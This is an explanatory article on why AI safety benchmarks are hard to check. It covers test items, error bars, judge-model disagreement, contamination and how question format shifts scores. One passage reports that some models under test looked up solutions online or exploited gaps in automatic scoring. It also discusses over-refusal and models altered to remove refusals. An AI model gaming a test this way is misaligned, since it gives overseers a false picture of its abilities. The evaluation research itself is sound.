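# Transparency of AI safety benchmarks: why published tests are hard to make rigorous and interpretable

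## What a safety benchmark is and what outsiders need in order to check one

A benchmark, in artificial intelligence, is a fixed set of test items and a method of scoring the answers, which researchers share so that they can compare models. A safety benchmark compares how safely models behave, or how dangerous their abilities are. Developers publish the results in the model report (also called a system card or model card) that accompanies a new model. Several provisions of the EU's AI Act also rely on benchmarks, according to *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), in which European Commission researchers review about 100 critical studies. In January 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests advanced models, released draft guidance on running such tests for comment. The draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated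 Benchmark Evaluations*, says that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge".

### One test item, from prompt to claim

Suppose an invented benchmark contains 400 requests that a model should refuse. Item 212 reads, "My neighbour is away until Sunday. How do I open the back door without leaving marks?" Whoever wrote the item chose to include burglary in the test but not, say, tax fraud. They also chose wording that allows an innocent reading, since the neighbour may have asked someone to feed the cat.

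Whoever runs the test then has to decide how to present the item to the model. The item can be sent alone or after a system prompt, the standing instructions that a company places before the user's words. The product's safety filters can be on or off. The model can answer once or five times, and because most models pick their words partly at random, five attempts may produce four refusals and one answer with the requested instructions. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten governments' AI testing bodies, lists these choices in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The list also includes which firm's servers run the model, because the same model can have materially different abilities on different hosts.

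Suppose the model replies that it can't help with break-ins, then adds a paragraph on which kinds of latch are easiest to slip. Whether that counts as a refusal depends on the scorer, the whole procedure that turns an answer into "safe" or "unsafe": the judge, its instructions, the scale and the cut-off. The judge is often another AI model (a judge model), since few people want to read thousands of answers. This answer may pass if the judge is told to check whether the model declined, but it probably fails if the judge is told to check whether the answer would help a burglar. If the judge marks on a scale from one to five, somebody has also picked the point at which "slightly helpful" becomes "unsafe".

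Suppose the judge marks the answers to item 212 and 15 other items as unsafe. The violation rate, the share of answers marked unsafe, is then 16 out of 400, or 4%. Taking a plain average is another choice, and it gives a tip about latches the same weight as a recipe for poison elsewhere in the set. The developer then announces that "this model is safe".

*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between measurements, evaluations and claims. The 16 out of 400 is a measurement. Reading it as "the model rarely helps with crimes of this sort" is an evaluation, and "this model is safe" is a claim. The claim covers everybody who will ever use the model, including people who rephrase after a first refusal, while the measurement covers only 400 requests, typed in one way and marked by one judge.

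### Tests of behaviour and tests of ability

The burglary benchmark tests whether a model will help with a harmful request, and its result is often a refusal rate, the share of requests that the model declines. Evaluators call this a propensity evaluation. Capability evaluations test for dangerous abilities, such as whether the model could help a novice make a weapon, or break into a computer network, if it tried. Refusing 95% of harmful requests is good news, but correctly answering 95% of the questions in an expert exam on handling viruses is a reason to worry. A more capable model can therefore be less safe. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026), a review of 210 safety benchmarks, notes that GPT-5 may rank below the far weaker GPT-2 on safety because only GPT-5 could produce a weapon design.

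A refusal also counts as a pass in a test of behaviour, but in a test of ability it hides what the tester wants to see. Testers of ability therefore need elicitation, the effort to get a model's best performance through prompts, tools, training or repeated attempts. Weak elicitation makes a dangerous model look harmless, because the result is identical to that of a model that lacks the ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says more generally that performance depends heavily on the particular examples and prompts, which makes it difficult to prove with high confidence that a system cannot do a dangerous task.

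Elicitation can also push a score too high. A tester who repeatedly adjusts the prompt on the items used for the final score will end up with a prompt that suits those items. The International Network counts this among the most common and consequential mistakes in the field. As a starting point, it suggests tuning on 70–80% of the items and reporting results only on the rest, which the tester should not look at beforehand.

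In a test of behaviour, a model that refuses every request has a violation rate of zero, but it is useless. Researchers therefore built over-refusal benchmarks, which consist of harmless requests that sound harmful. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models through 56 benchmarks and found that models with high scores on refusal tend to do worse on over-refusal. A low violation rate may partly reflect caution rather than good judgement, and the rate alone doesn't show how much.

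Both kinds of score have consequences when there is a threshold, a result set in advance at which a grade changes or a company must act. If the publisher of the burglary benchmark labels any model that scores below 5% "safe", the model that scored 4% gets the label, but its score depends partly on luck.

### How much of a score is chance

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items of a test as a random draw from a much larger pool of items that could have been in it. Another draw would have given a somewhat different score, and the standard error estimates how different. For a proportion *p* measured on *n* independent items, it is

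SE = √( *p* (1 − *p*) / *n* )

With *p* = 0.04 and *n* = 400, the standard error is √(0.04 × 0.96 / 400) ≈ 0.0098, or about one percentage point. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from 2.1% to 5.9%. This range includes the 5% threshold, so the model could well have failed to earn its label on a different, equally fair set of 400 requests.

That estimate is optimistic because it assumes the items are independent. Suppose the 400 items are really 100 requests, each worded four ways, and the model responds the same way to all four wordings. The test then has only 100 independent observations, and the standard error doubles to two points. On a real reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the corrected standard error was about three times the uncorrected one.

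The formula also fails on small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of 3 to 100 items and found that the usual intervals were too narrow. When a model commits no violations, *p* and the standard error are both zero, so the interval has no width and wrongly implies certainty. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson score interval, an older formula that works better near zero. For a model with no violations in 400 items, the Wilson interval still extends to almost 1%. At that upper limit, a million requests of the same kind would produce more than 9,000 unsafe answers.

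All of these intervals are calculated as if the verdicts were correct. If the judge model regularly misclassifies lectures about latches as refusals, the violation rate will be wrong and the standard error will not reflect this.

### Three kinds of checking

An outsider may want to recompute a score, understand what it means, or judge whether it supports a decision based on it. Someone who can do one of these may still be unable to do the others.

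Recomputing a result takes the most material. The International Network tells evaluators to keep full logs of the tested model's answers and the judge's verdicts, along with the model version, the host, the version of the test code and every setting. An outsider can use the logs to recalculate the scores or run a different judge over the same answers, and can repeat the whole test if given the test items and access to the model.

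To check a benchmark, outsiders may need the full prompts as well as the test items. Desai and colleagues compared their model rankings with those from HELM, an earlier large benchmarking study, on 14 tests that both had run. On ten of the tests the rankings agreed well, with an average correlation of 0.74 (1 means the same order, 0 means no relation). On the other four, which required a free-text answer to match a label exactly, the average was 0.25. The likely cause is that HELM included worked examples in its prompts and Desai and colleagues did not. The correlations are crude because only three models appeared in both studies, but this difference in prompts, which few readers would think to ask about, was apparently enough to change the rankings.

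Understanding a score depends on construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it claims to measure. One way to probe it is to check whether two tests of the same thing rank models in a similar order. In the data of Desai and colleagues, tests of abilities such as reasoning mostly do, but tests of refusal, bias and skill at detecting unsafe content often do not, and some pairs have correlations near or below zero. The researchers note that "bias" may cover several unrelated things, in which case the tests could all be sound and the shared label would be at fault. Even then, someone reading a model report could not tell from the label what was measured.

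One of their cases, the widely used bias test BBQ, shows a more serious problem. A BBQ item might say that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then ask who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may answer "John" because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. Model rankings on BBQ accuracy follow rankings on reasoning tests more closely than they follow rankings on other bias tests. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result in recent commercial releases, and an outsider who reproduced it exactly would still learn rather little about bias.

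Judging the decision requires comparing the claim with what was measured. Salaudeen and colleagues argue that the further a claim goes beyond the measurement, the more evidence it needs. In their example, a count of harmful answers to medical questions can give some evidence of a model's safety in that setting, but a claim that the model is ready for use needs further evidence that the count captured the range of possible harms and fits medical standards. To judge the burglary benchmark's "safe" label, an outsider would want to know why the threshold is 5%, whether anybody set it before seeing the result, and what the developer knows about users who try a second time.

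### What benchmark authors document

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) made the largest attempt to find out how much of this information benchmark developers supply. They began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, screened the titles and abstracts and left 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers then reviewed these and kept 445, each of which introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each article, a reviewer filled in a long questionnaire on the concept being tested, the tasks, the scoring and the claims.

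| Question | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defines the concept it tests | 78.2% |
| Takes at least some items from existing benchmarks | 42.6% |
| Uses random sampling to choose at least some items | 17.1% |
| Uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |
| Offers evidence that it measures what it claims to | 53.4% |

So more than a fifth leave their concept undefined. The paper classes 47.8% of the existing definitions as contested, and gives "harmlessness" as a typical example. The 16.0% is the most troubling figure for anyone comparing models, because without an error estimate a reader can't tell a real difference from chance. The 17.1% makes the existing estimates less reliable, since the standard error assumes that items were sampled at random.

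Some of these numbers are uncertain. A second reviewer went over 46 of the articles, and the two reviewers agreed 53.7% of the time on whether an article defines its concept, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses. The paper also gives two figures for reuse, 42.6% in its results and 38.2% in its recommendations, though the lower figure covers both earlier benchmarks and human exams. Its appendix counts 225 contested definitions and 203 agreed ones, which reverses the majority in the main text. The evidence supports nothing more precise than "about half". The press release, the Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025), went further and stated that around half of the benchmarks test abstract ideas without clearly defining them.

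Only 8.1% of the benchmarks in the review concern alignment, the category closest to safety, and the search left out tests that companies release without submitting them to a conference. The review is therefore strong evidence about common practice in the research field, but weaker evidence about the tests in any given model report.

### Openness against secrecy

Reusing old items also carries the risk that models have already seen them. Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. It can happen without bad intent, because developers train on text gathered from the web, where published benchmarks also appear. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety testing, points out that a benchmark free of contamination today may be contaminated after the next round of data collection. Outsiders can seldom tell whether this has happened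 because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, most developers neither track contamination nor disclose it.

Gaming, the broader problem, means raising a test score without improving the quality the test is meant to measure. A developer who has read item 212 can train the model to refuse questions about neighbours' doors without changing the rest of its behaviour. Models can also game a test while taking it. CAISI found in its own test logs that some models had looked up solutions on the internet and others had exploited gaps in the automatic scoring.

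The basic conflict in the field is that publishing a test's items lets anyone check it but also lets developers train on them. Keeping the items private reduces contamination, and some public bodies now favour this approach. In July 2026 NIST, the US standards agency to which CAISI belongs, launched a programme that tests models on data they have not seen, initially models that handle images as well as text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. But when a test is secret, outsiders cannot notice that an item is ambiguous or that the judge misread an answer. Desai and colleagues had to leave out every benchmark whose items were not public, so the kind of study that exposed the problems with BBQ cannot cover secret tests.

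As a compromise, Bean and colleagues recommend publishing most of the items and holding some back. A model that does much better on the public items than on comparable hidden ones has probably seen the public ones, or something like them. Outsiders still have to trust whoever keeps the hidden set. But the keeper of a private test can publish much of what outsiders need without revealing any questions, including the definition of the concept, the judge's instructions, the cut-off, the number of items and how they were chosen, and the standard error.

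## Five harm benchmarks that score the same answers differently

The invented reply about door latches could pass or fail depending on the judge's instructions. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how much such choices matter in five real benchmarks: HarmEval, HEx-PHI, JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT and ForbiddenQuestions. All five take their harm categories from the usage policies of large AI companies, which list what customers may not do with a model, so a reader could reasonably expect them to measure the same thing.

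### Twenty-five combinations

The experiment splits each of the five benchmarks into a set of prompts and a scorer. Any scorer can mark the answers to any prompts, so there are 25 combinations, five of which are the benchmarks' own pairings. Khan and Hadfield-Menell ran all 25 on 13 open models, whose weights anyone can download. Four are ordinary chat models of seven to nine billion parameters, such as Llama-3.1-8B. Three are "abliterated", meaning someone has altered their weights to remove their tendency to refuse requests. The other six are popular models that outside developers had trained further, some for finance or medicine.

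Each model answered each prompt once, and all five scorers marked that same answer. Any gap between two scores must therefore come from the scoring rather than from chance differences between answers.

The ForbiddenQuestions scorer marks about 97% of the answers to its own prompts as unsafe, which suggests that the models help with nearly everything. The other four scorers give far lower figures for the same answers.

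| Scorer | Judge model | Scale | What counts as unsafe | ForbiddenQuestions answers marked unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | ChatGLM2-6B | yes/no | Gives some level of answer | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | GPT-4o mini | 0 to 1 | Does not refuse, and is specific and convincing | about 45% |
| HarmEval | GPT-4o mini | yes/no | Raises an ethical concern | about 35% |
| HEx-PHI | GPT-4o mini | 1 to 5, unsafe from 4 | Includes content that the usage policy prohibits | about 29% |
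| JailbreakBench | Llama-3-70B | yes/no | Contains specific harmful details | about 12% |

The ForbiddenQuestions scorer also flagged nearly everything when it marked answers to the other benchmarks' prompts, so its own prompts don't explain the 97%. Such a scorer can't distinguish safer models from less safe ones, so Khan and Hadfield-Menell left it out of their model rankings. JailbreakBench is at the other extreme. Under its scoring instructions, which *HarmMetric Eval* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reproduces, an answer may begin with "Sure" and still be safe if the harmful content never follows.

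Three of the scorers use the same judge model, GPT-4o mini, but their results still range from 29% to 45%. Their instructions, scales and cut-offs must account for that part of the disagreement. Which of these scorers is stricter also varies. HarmEval looks much harsher than StrongREJECT when each is paired with its own benchmark's prompts, with average unsafe scores of 0.57 and 0.21, but StrongREJECT gives the higher figure on the ForbiddenQuestions answers. This can't be learned from the published pairings because they change the prompts and the scorer together.

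The cut-offs are also a matter of judgment. Khan and Hadfield-Menell count a 4 or 5 on the HEx-PHI scale as unsafe. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) uses a nearly identical scale but also counts a 3, which means the model engages with the request and takes no precautions. In the crossed experiment, the HEx-PHI scores cluster at the two ends of the scale, so moving the cut-off would probably change the results less than if more scores fell in the middle. Khan and Hadfield-Menell give no cut-off for StrongREJECT, and their 45% may be an average of scores between 0 and 1 rather than a share of answers.

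The experiment's versions of the benchmarks' own scorers are not quite the originals. *SafeInfer* (2024) used GPT-4 as the judge for HarmEval, and *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) used it for HEx-PHI. The experiment used GPT-4o mini for both.

### Whether scorers matter more than prompts

Khan and Hadfield-Menell compared the two sources of disagreement by calculating the standard deviation of the unsafe rates, first when they swapped the scorers and kept the prompts fixed, then when they swapped the prompts and kept the scorer fixed. The median standard deviation was 0.155 for scorers and 0.099 for prompts. For comparison, the four lower figures in the table above have a standard deviation of about 0.14.

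The statistical support for this difference is weak. Swapping scorers produced the larger spread for only eight of the 13 models, and 13 coin tosses give eight or more heads 29% of the time. A signed-rank test, which also accounts for the size of each difference, gives p = 0.05, but it is one-sided, so it checks only for a difference in the expected direction. It also treats the models as independent, although several belong to the same Llama family. Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the result suggestive. Their choice of benchmarks may also have biased the result, since they picked five whose prompts draw on similar policies but did not try to find similar scorers.

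It is safer to conclude that the scorer matters a great deal, whether or not it matters more than the prompts. How much it matters depends on how the prompts were written. Scorers disagreed least about answers to the StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench prompts (average standard deviations of 0.107 and 0.108). StrongREJECT selected prompts with specific, verifiable answers, and JailbreakBench selected tasks that a model can carry out in a single text. Scorers disagreed most about answers to the HarmEval prompts (0.197), which its creators had filtered with a toxicity classifier. That filter favours nasty wording, but a nastily worded question may have no clearly harmful answer.

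Khan and Hadfield-Menell also find that JailbreakBench's scorer gives the most consistent results across prompt sets, with a standard deviation of 0.056, and they credit its strict, explicit rule. The rule may be the reason, but the results of a scorer that rarely flags anything can't vary much. The ForbiddenQuestions scorer, which flags most answers, is also consistent, yet it is useless for comparing models.

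### Which models changed places

If two scorers differed only in strictness, the stricter one would flag more of every model's answers, but the order of the models would stay the same and they could still be compared. To see whether the order changed, Khan and Hadfield-Menell ranked the 13 models in each combination from 1 (least safe) to 13 (safest).

The models at either end of the ranking hardly moved. Google's Gemma-2-9B stayed between 11th and 13th place, and two of the abliterated models stayed between first and fourth. The order in the middle was much less stable. WiroAI-Finance, a model further trained on financial material, ranged over nine places. Meditron3, a medical model, and Llama-Finance-8B each ranged over six. So almost any of these benchmarks can identify a model that no longer tends to refuse, but a buyer choosing between two middling models may get a different answer from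 each benchmark.

Some of these changes in rank could be due to chance. Models with nearly equal unsafe rates swap places easily, and with only one answer per prompt, we can't tell how much the ranking would change with a second set of answers. The experiment also covers only small open models. The gap between scorer effects and prompt effects was narrower among the four ordinary chat models, and large commercial models may behave differently.

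### Testing whether a category means the same thing everywhere

Model reports often give results by category, such as fraud or privacy. Khan and Hadfield-Menell tested whether a category means the same thing in different benchmarks. They used the multitrait-multimethod test, which the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske published in 1959.

Suppose a school tests pupils in maths and spelling, each with a written and an oral exam. If the exams measure the subjects, pupils who do well in written maths should also do well in oral maths. If the written maths results are closer to the written spelling results than to the oral maths results, the exams probably measure how good pupils are at written exams. In the experiment, the harm categories correspond to the subjects and the benchmarks to the kinds of exam. A category passes if different benchmarks rank the models on it more similarly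 than a single benchmark ranks them on different categories.

Fraud passes because different benchmarks' rankings on it have an average correlation of 0.842, higher than the 0.813 between fraud and other categories within the same benchmark. Adult content, physical harm and economic harm also pass, each by less than 0.01. Illegal activity, malware and financial advice narrowly fail. Privacy fails badly, with a correlation of 0.290 across benchmarks and 0.685 within them. Political campaigning (0.372 against 0.759) and the combined category of hate, harassment and violence (0.387 against 0.719) also fail badly.

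The narrow passes and failures could easily be luck, because the margin is only 0.03 and, with 13 models, a rank correlation of 0.84 has a 95% confidence interval of very roughly 0.5 to 0.95. The fraud result shows that benchmarks agree on which models help with fraud. It gives almost no evidence that fraud is a separate quality, because a model's rank on fraud predicts its rank on everything else nearly as well as it predicts its fraud rank on other benchmarks. Both ranks may simply reflect how readily the model complies.

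The privacy gap is much harder to attribute to chance. It means a developer could truthfully report that its model beats a rival in one benchmark's privacy category, even if the rival scores better in another benchmark's privacy category. Khan and Hadfield-Menell matched the categories only by their labels, so the prompts may cover different things, as those labelled "bias" seem to in Desai and colleagues' data.

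Khan and Hadfield-Menell also read the prompts on which scorers disagreed most. One type of prompt asks how surveillance cameras or data breaches can expose private information. Some scorers penalise any substantial explanation, while others flag only instructions that somebody could follow. Another type asks how a person might react to the secret collection of their travel history, and scorers differ on whether discussing the ethics of this collection counts as taking part in it. Broad rubrics such as HarmEval's may also flag refusals that explain why.

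### How judge models go wrong

The crossed experiment shows that the scorers disagree, but not which is right, because no human marked the answers. It also swaps whole scorers, so the judge model, instructions, worked examples, scale and cut-off mostly change together. Other recent work partly fills these gaps.

In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) kept the judge model fixed and changed only its instructions. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, marked six models' answers to the 400 prompts of HarmBench, another widely used harm benchmark. It marked them under 12 versions of the instructions, all with the same definition of harm. The share of DeepSeek V3's answers judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Changes in phrasing alone shifted this share by up to 20.1 percentage points. GPT-4.1's share varied by only 2.1 points across all 12 versions.

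Most of the instability comes from copyright requests, which make up a quarter of the test. Their results varied by 39.6 points, while no other category, including weapons and cybercrime, varied by more than 5.4. Whether a paraphrase of a protected text is harmful is an open question, and the verdict seems to depend, more or less by accident, on how the instructions are worded.

Worked examples in the instructions can also change a judge's verdicts. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a test of whether models respect human rights, a judge model called Fanar missed 14 to 20 violations for every false alarm when it had no examples, and about five when it had a few.

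Studies that compare judge models with people find errors in both directions. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test by government AI institutes in which human annotators checked a judge model's verdicts in ten languages. The annotators disagreed with the judge on more than 5% of answers in six of the languages, and on 18.9% in Japanese. Most often, the judge had passed an answer that opened with a warning but then supplied the harmful content. In English, disagreement was highest on privacy, one of the categories that the five benchmarks also score differently.

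*SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that take spoken input, found the opposite error. People and a judge model marked the same 500 answers. The judge missed three unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 43 safe ones, all of which began with a clear refusal and went on to explain the danger or suggest something legal. Different judges can therefore miss harm that follows a polite preamble or flag a helpful explanation that follows a refusal. More answers are now easy to misjudge because newer refusals tend to give reasons instead of one curt sentence.

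Judge models agree more on blatantly harmful material than on subtler cases. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) gave six judge models the same answers and measured agreement with a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. The judges' agreement on safety was 0.60 for English answers about violence, crime and similar topics, but −0.04 for advice in regulated fields such as finance and for automated decisions about people. The judges still gave matching verdicts 74% of the time in this second group, which would obscure the disagreement if only raw figures were reported. Most judges called nearly every answer in the group safe, while Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of them unsafe on the grounds that a model shouldn't give this kind of advice.

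Deliberate attacks on a model's safeguards make judging harder still. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges' verdicts with 6,642 human labels on answers obtained largely through such attacks, and found that accuracy was often close to chance. The sample contains only answers that another judge had flagged, which excludes the plain refusals that any judge gets right. Accuracy in everyday use should therefore be higher.

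Some papers, however, report close agreement between judge models and people. *JailbreakBench* (2024) found that its judge agreed with the majority of three human experts more than 90% of the time. In *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025), a vote among five judge models matched the human consensus on 92.2% of verdicts, and most disagreements about harm were over borderline answers that people also disagree on. *UniSAFE* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle both text and images, found that three judge models and human annotators all ranked the tested models in the same order. Changing only the judge model may therefore have little effect on a ranking when the instructions are good and the tested models' scores are far apart.

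This doesn't always hold. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) found that the choice of judge moved a medical model's share of appropriate answers by up to about 0.20. The ranking of the models also changed when the researchers excluded each company's judge from marking that company's model. The evidence that GPT-5.5 favours itself is thin, since the confidence interval includes zero, but a developer that uses one of its models to mark another has an obvious reason to check for this bias.

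### Correcting a score for the judge's mistakes

If people mark a sample of the same answers, a known error rate can be removed from a score. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a formula from medical screening. For a violation rate it reads

true rate = ( *p* + *q*₀ − 1 ) / ( *q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1 )

where *p* is the share of answers that the judge flags, *q*₁ is the share of truly unsafe answers that it catches, and *q*₀ is the share of truly safe answers that it passes.

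In the SARSteer figures, the judge correctly labelled 183 of 186 unsafe answers, so *q*₁ is 0.984, and 271 of 314 safe ones, so *q*₀ is 0.863. If this judge reported a violation rate of 20% for some other model, the formula would give a corrected rate of (0.20 + 0.863 − 1) / (0.863 + 0.984 − 1), or about 7%. A model that never gave an unsafe answer would still have a reported violation rate of nearly 14%, too high to meet the burglary benchmark's 5% threshold.

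If the judge reported 5%, the formula would give a negative rate, which is impossible. That result would suggest that the judge makes fewer false alarms on this model than on the models in the sample. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that a correction worked out on one model's answers may not suit another's, and that anyone who uses the same correction for both should justify it.

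The formula fails for a judge that flags everything, because *q*₁ is then 1, *q*₀ is 0, and the denominator is zero. Such a judge's verdicts carry no information about the true rate. The ForbiddenQuestions scorer is close to this case, so a statistical correction could do little to fix its 97%.

### Publishing the scoring and narrowing the claim

Khan and Hadfield-Menell want developers to publish the full scoring configuration with each score. This includes the judge model and its version, its settings, the instructions and rubric, any policy text and worked examples, the scale, the cut-off, the rule for combining verdicts, and evidence that the judge's verdicts match human ones. They also want developers to disclose which other benchmarks and scorers they considered, and whether the result holds with a different scorer. Otherwise, a developer with a legal duty to evaluate its model could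 try several scorers and report only the score that makes the model look safest.

Most of this takes little work, because the developer already has the configuration and running a second scorer over stored answers is much easier than running the whole test again. The main objection is that a developer that knows the judge and its instructions can train a model to satisfy that judge. To prevent this, JailbreakBench, which publishes its judge, forbids people who submit attacks or defences from using it. A public leaderboard can make such a rule but may find it hard to enforce. A developer that marks its own model already has the judge, so keeping the judge secret doesn't prevent gaming and only stops outsiders from checking the results.

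Their next proposal, to recalibrate judges regularly, takes more work. Evaluators would have to test the judge against human verdicts on current models' answers in each category, with special attention to long answers and to refusals that come with explanations. In one example from Lee and colleagues, the judge catches 90% of one kind of answer and 70% of the other, and it takes about 200 human labels to get the confidence interval under ten percentage points. At that rate, ten categories would need 2,000 labels, and a new model might need a fresh set. Replacing an outdated judge also means that new scores can't be compared with older ones unless somebody runs the new judge on the old answers.

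Khan and Hadfield-Menell also ask developers to limit each safety claim to what they have validated. On their evidence, a claim about fraud can rely on agreement between benchmarks, but a claim about privacy needs several benchmarks or human review. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, reach a similar view of HarmBench from the results of 81 models. If the score reflected a single tendency to refuse, a statistical model with one trait should predict well which prompts each AI model passes. A version with separate traits for direct requests, requests set in a longer scenario, and copyright predicted held-out results better, with an error of 0.258 compared with 0.322 for the best single-trait version. Two AI models with the same HarmBench score can therefore have different weaknesses, and a developer whose model does well on direct requests would need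 separate evidence to claim that it also refuses requests set in a longer scenario.

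## How question format and surrounding software change a safety score

The way a question reaches the model can change its answer, whereas the scorer only changes how an existing answer is judged. In late 2024, government testers in the US, the UK and Singapore ran the same maths benchmark on the same model, and each got a different result. They traced the differences to how their code extracted the model's answers and how long it let those answers run. After reading about this, a researcher decided to measure how much safety scores depend on test conditions. The researcher's account, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, appeared in February 2026, and a revision of the study on 1 October 2026 replaced many of its figures.

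### Four ways to run the same items

The study tested six models on four benchmarks with 2,617 items in total. The models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V3.2 and Mistral Large 2. BBQ, the bias test with items like the one about Maria and John, supplied 800 items. TruthfulQA supplied 817 questions, each with a tempting wrong answer based on a common misconception. Another 500 items tested sycophancy. In these, a user with evident views asks for an opinion, and the model passes if it doesn't simply agree. The last 500, from XSTest and OR-Bench, mix 125 harmful requests with 375 harmless ones to catch over-refusal as well.

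Companies often run a model inside a scaffold, software that may split up a task, give the model tools or make it check its own work. Every model answered the items both directly and through three simple scaffolds.

| Set-up | What happens to the question | Safe answers | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The model answers in one go | 75.9% | – |
| ReAct | The model reasons in steps and may use a calculator, a text search and a scratchpad | 75.1% | −0.8 (−1.2 to −0.2) |
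| Multi-agent | A second copy of the model criticises the draft, and the first may revise it once | 75.0% | −0.8 (−1.5 to −0.2) |
| Map-reduce | The model splits the question into parts, answers each separately and combines the answers | 68.6% | −7.3 (−8.1 to −6.4) |

These rates pool 60,112 scored answers. The researcher discarded another 2,696, mostly sycophancy answers attributed to the Gemini model under test but supplied by an older one. "Safe" means something different on each benchmark (a true answer on TruthfulQA, an appropriate refusal on XSTest), so the pooled rates are only a rough summary.

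The researcher had decided beforehand that a difference of less than two points would be too small to affect a decision about using a model. The 90% intervals for ReAct and multi-agent lie entirely inside that margin. This equivalence test supports the claim that neither scaffold made a practical difference on average. Finding no significant difference would not have been enough, because a study can be too small to detect a difference that exists.

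The ReAct result is less informative than it looks because only about a quarter of the logged runs used a tool. The rest were a single call with a slightly different prompt. The multi-agent average obscures a fall of 7.6 points on BBQ and a rise of 4.1 on TruthfulQA. Some BBQ items state the fact needed to answer the question, such as that Maria lifts weights and John only stretches. On these items, accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9% when a critic looked for bias. A follow-up experiment suggests a reason for this drop. When strongly worded instructions told the models to look for bias, they wrongly answered "can't tell" on 31.6% of these items, up from 9.4%.

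### How map-reduce lost the answer options

Suppose a BBQ item asks who is strong and offers three options: Maria, John, or not enough information. Map-reduce handles it in three steps.

1. The model reads the whole item and writes sub-questions, such as "What do we know about John?"
2. A fresh call to the model, known as a worker, answers each sub-question. It sees neither the original question nor the options, so it doesn't know that "not enough information" is an acceptable answer.
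3. A final call receives the workers' answers along with the original question and its options, and picks one. By then a worker may already have talked itself into John.

The researcher logged the prompts in 150 map-reduce runs to check whether the options had disappeared. Half of the opening prompts contained option markers, but the markers appeared in none of the first worker's 150 prompts, 3 of the second worker's 148 and 5 of the third's 125.

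The researcher then gave the options back to the workers and reran 200 items from BBQ and TruthfulQA on five models. Opus had given 189 safe answers directly and 157 under map-reduce. With the options restored, it gave 186, recovering 91% of its loss. DeepSeek recovered 66%, Mistral 63%, GPT-5.2 40%, and Llama 4 none. The longer chain of reasoning is unlikely to explain the losses, because asking models to reason at length with the options in view changed their scores by between −0.4 and +5.5 points, while map-reduce lowered them by 5.5 to 30 points on the same kind of items.

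Missing options probably explain much of the damage for some models, but the later figures don't support a conclusion as simple as the February account's, that "the scaffold finding was actually a format finding". The version that restored the options also told workers to consider them, which may have helped in other ways. It is also unclear what the 7.3 points mean for a real product, because people who ask a chatbot about their colleagues don't usually supply lettered options that a scaffold could drop.

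### The same items without options

The lost options led the researcher to compare formats directly. Five models (all but Gemini) answered 220 items twice, once as multiple choice and once in their own words. Two of the five tests, a short quiz on facts about AI and a widely used general knowledge exam called MMLU, served as controls.

| Test | Items | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference in points |
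|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 70 | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 30 | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ (bias) | 60 | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | 10 | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU | 50 | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

A developer could therefore improve its sycophancy score by nearly 20 points without changing the model. The format also changed which model scored highest. GPT-5.2 led in multiple choice, with 57.1% to Opus's 42.1%, but Opus led in the open-ended version with 75.0%.

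Models may flatter more often when the flattering answer is one of the listed options. But the scoring also differed between the two formats. A program extracted the letter from each multiple-choice answer and compared it with a key, while a judge model, Gemini 3 Flash, marked the open-ended answers. The experiment can't separate how much of the 19.6-point difference came from the models' answers and how much came from the scoring.

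The February account argued that the judge was not lenient, because leniency should have raised the control scores too. This argument is weak because the quiz has only ten items, and the interval around its difference runs from −16 to +15 points. The judge also had separate instructions for each test, so it could have marked generously on sycophancy and strictly on MMLU. A model audited 30 open-ended BBQ answers and found no lenient verdicts, but blind marking by people would be a much better check.

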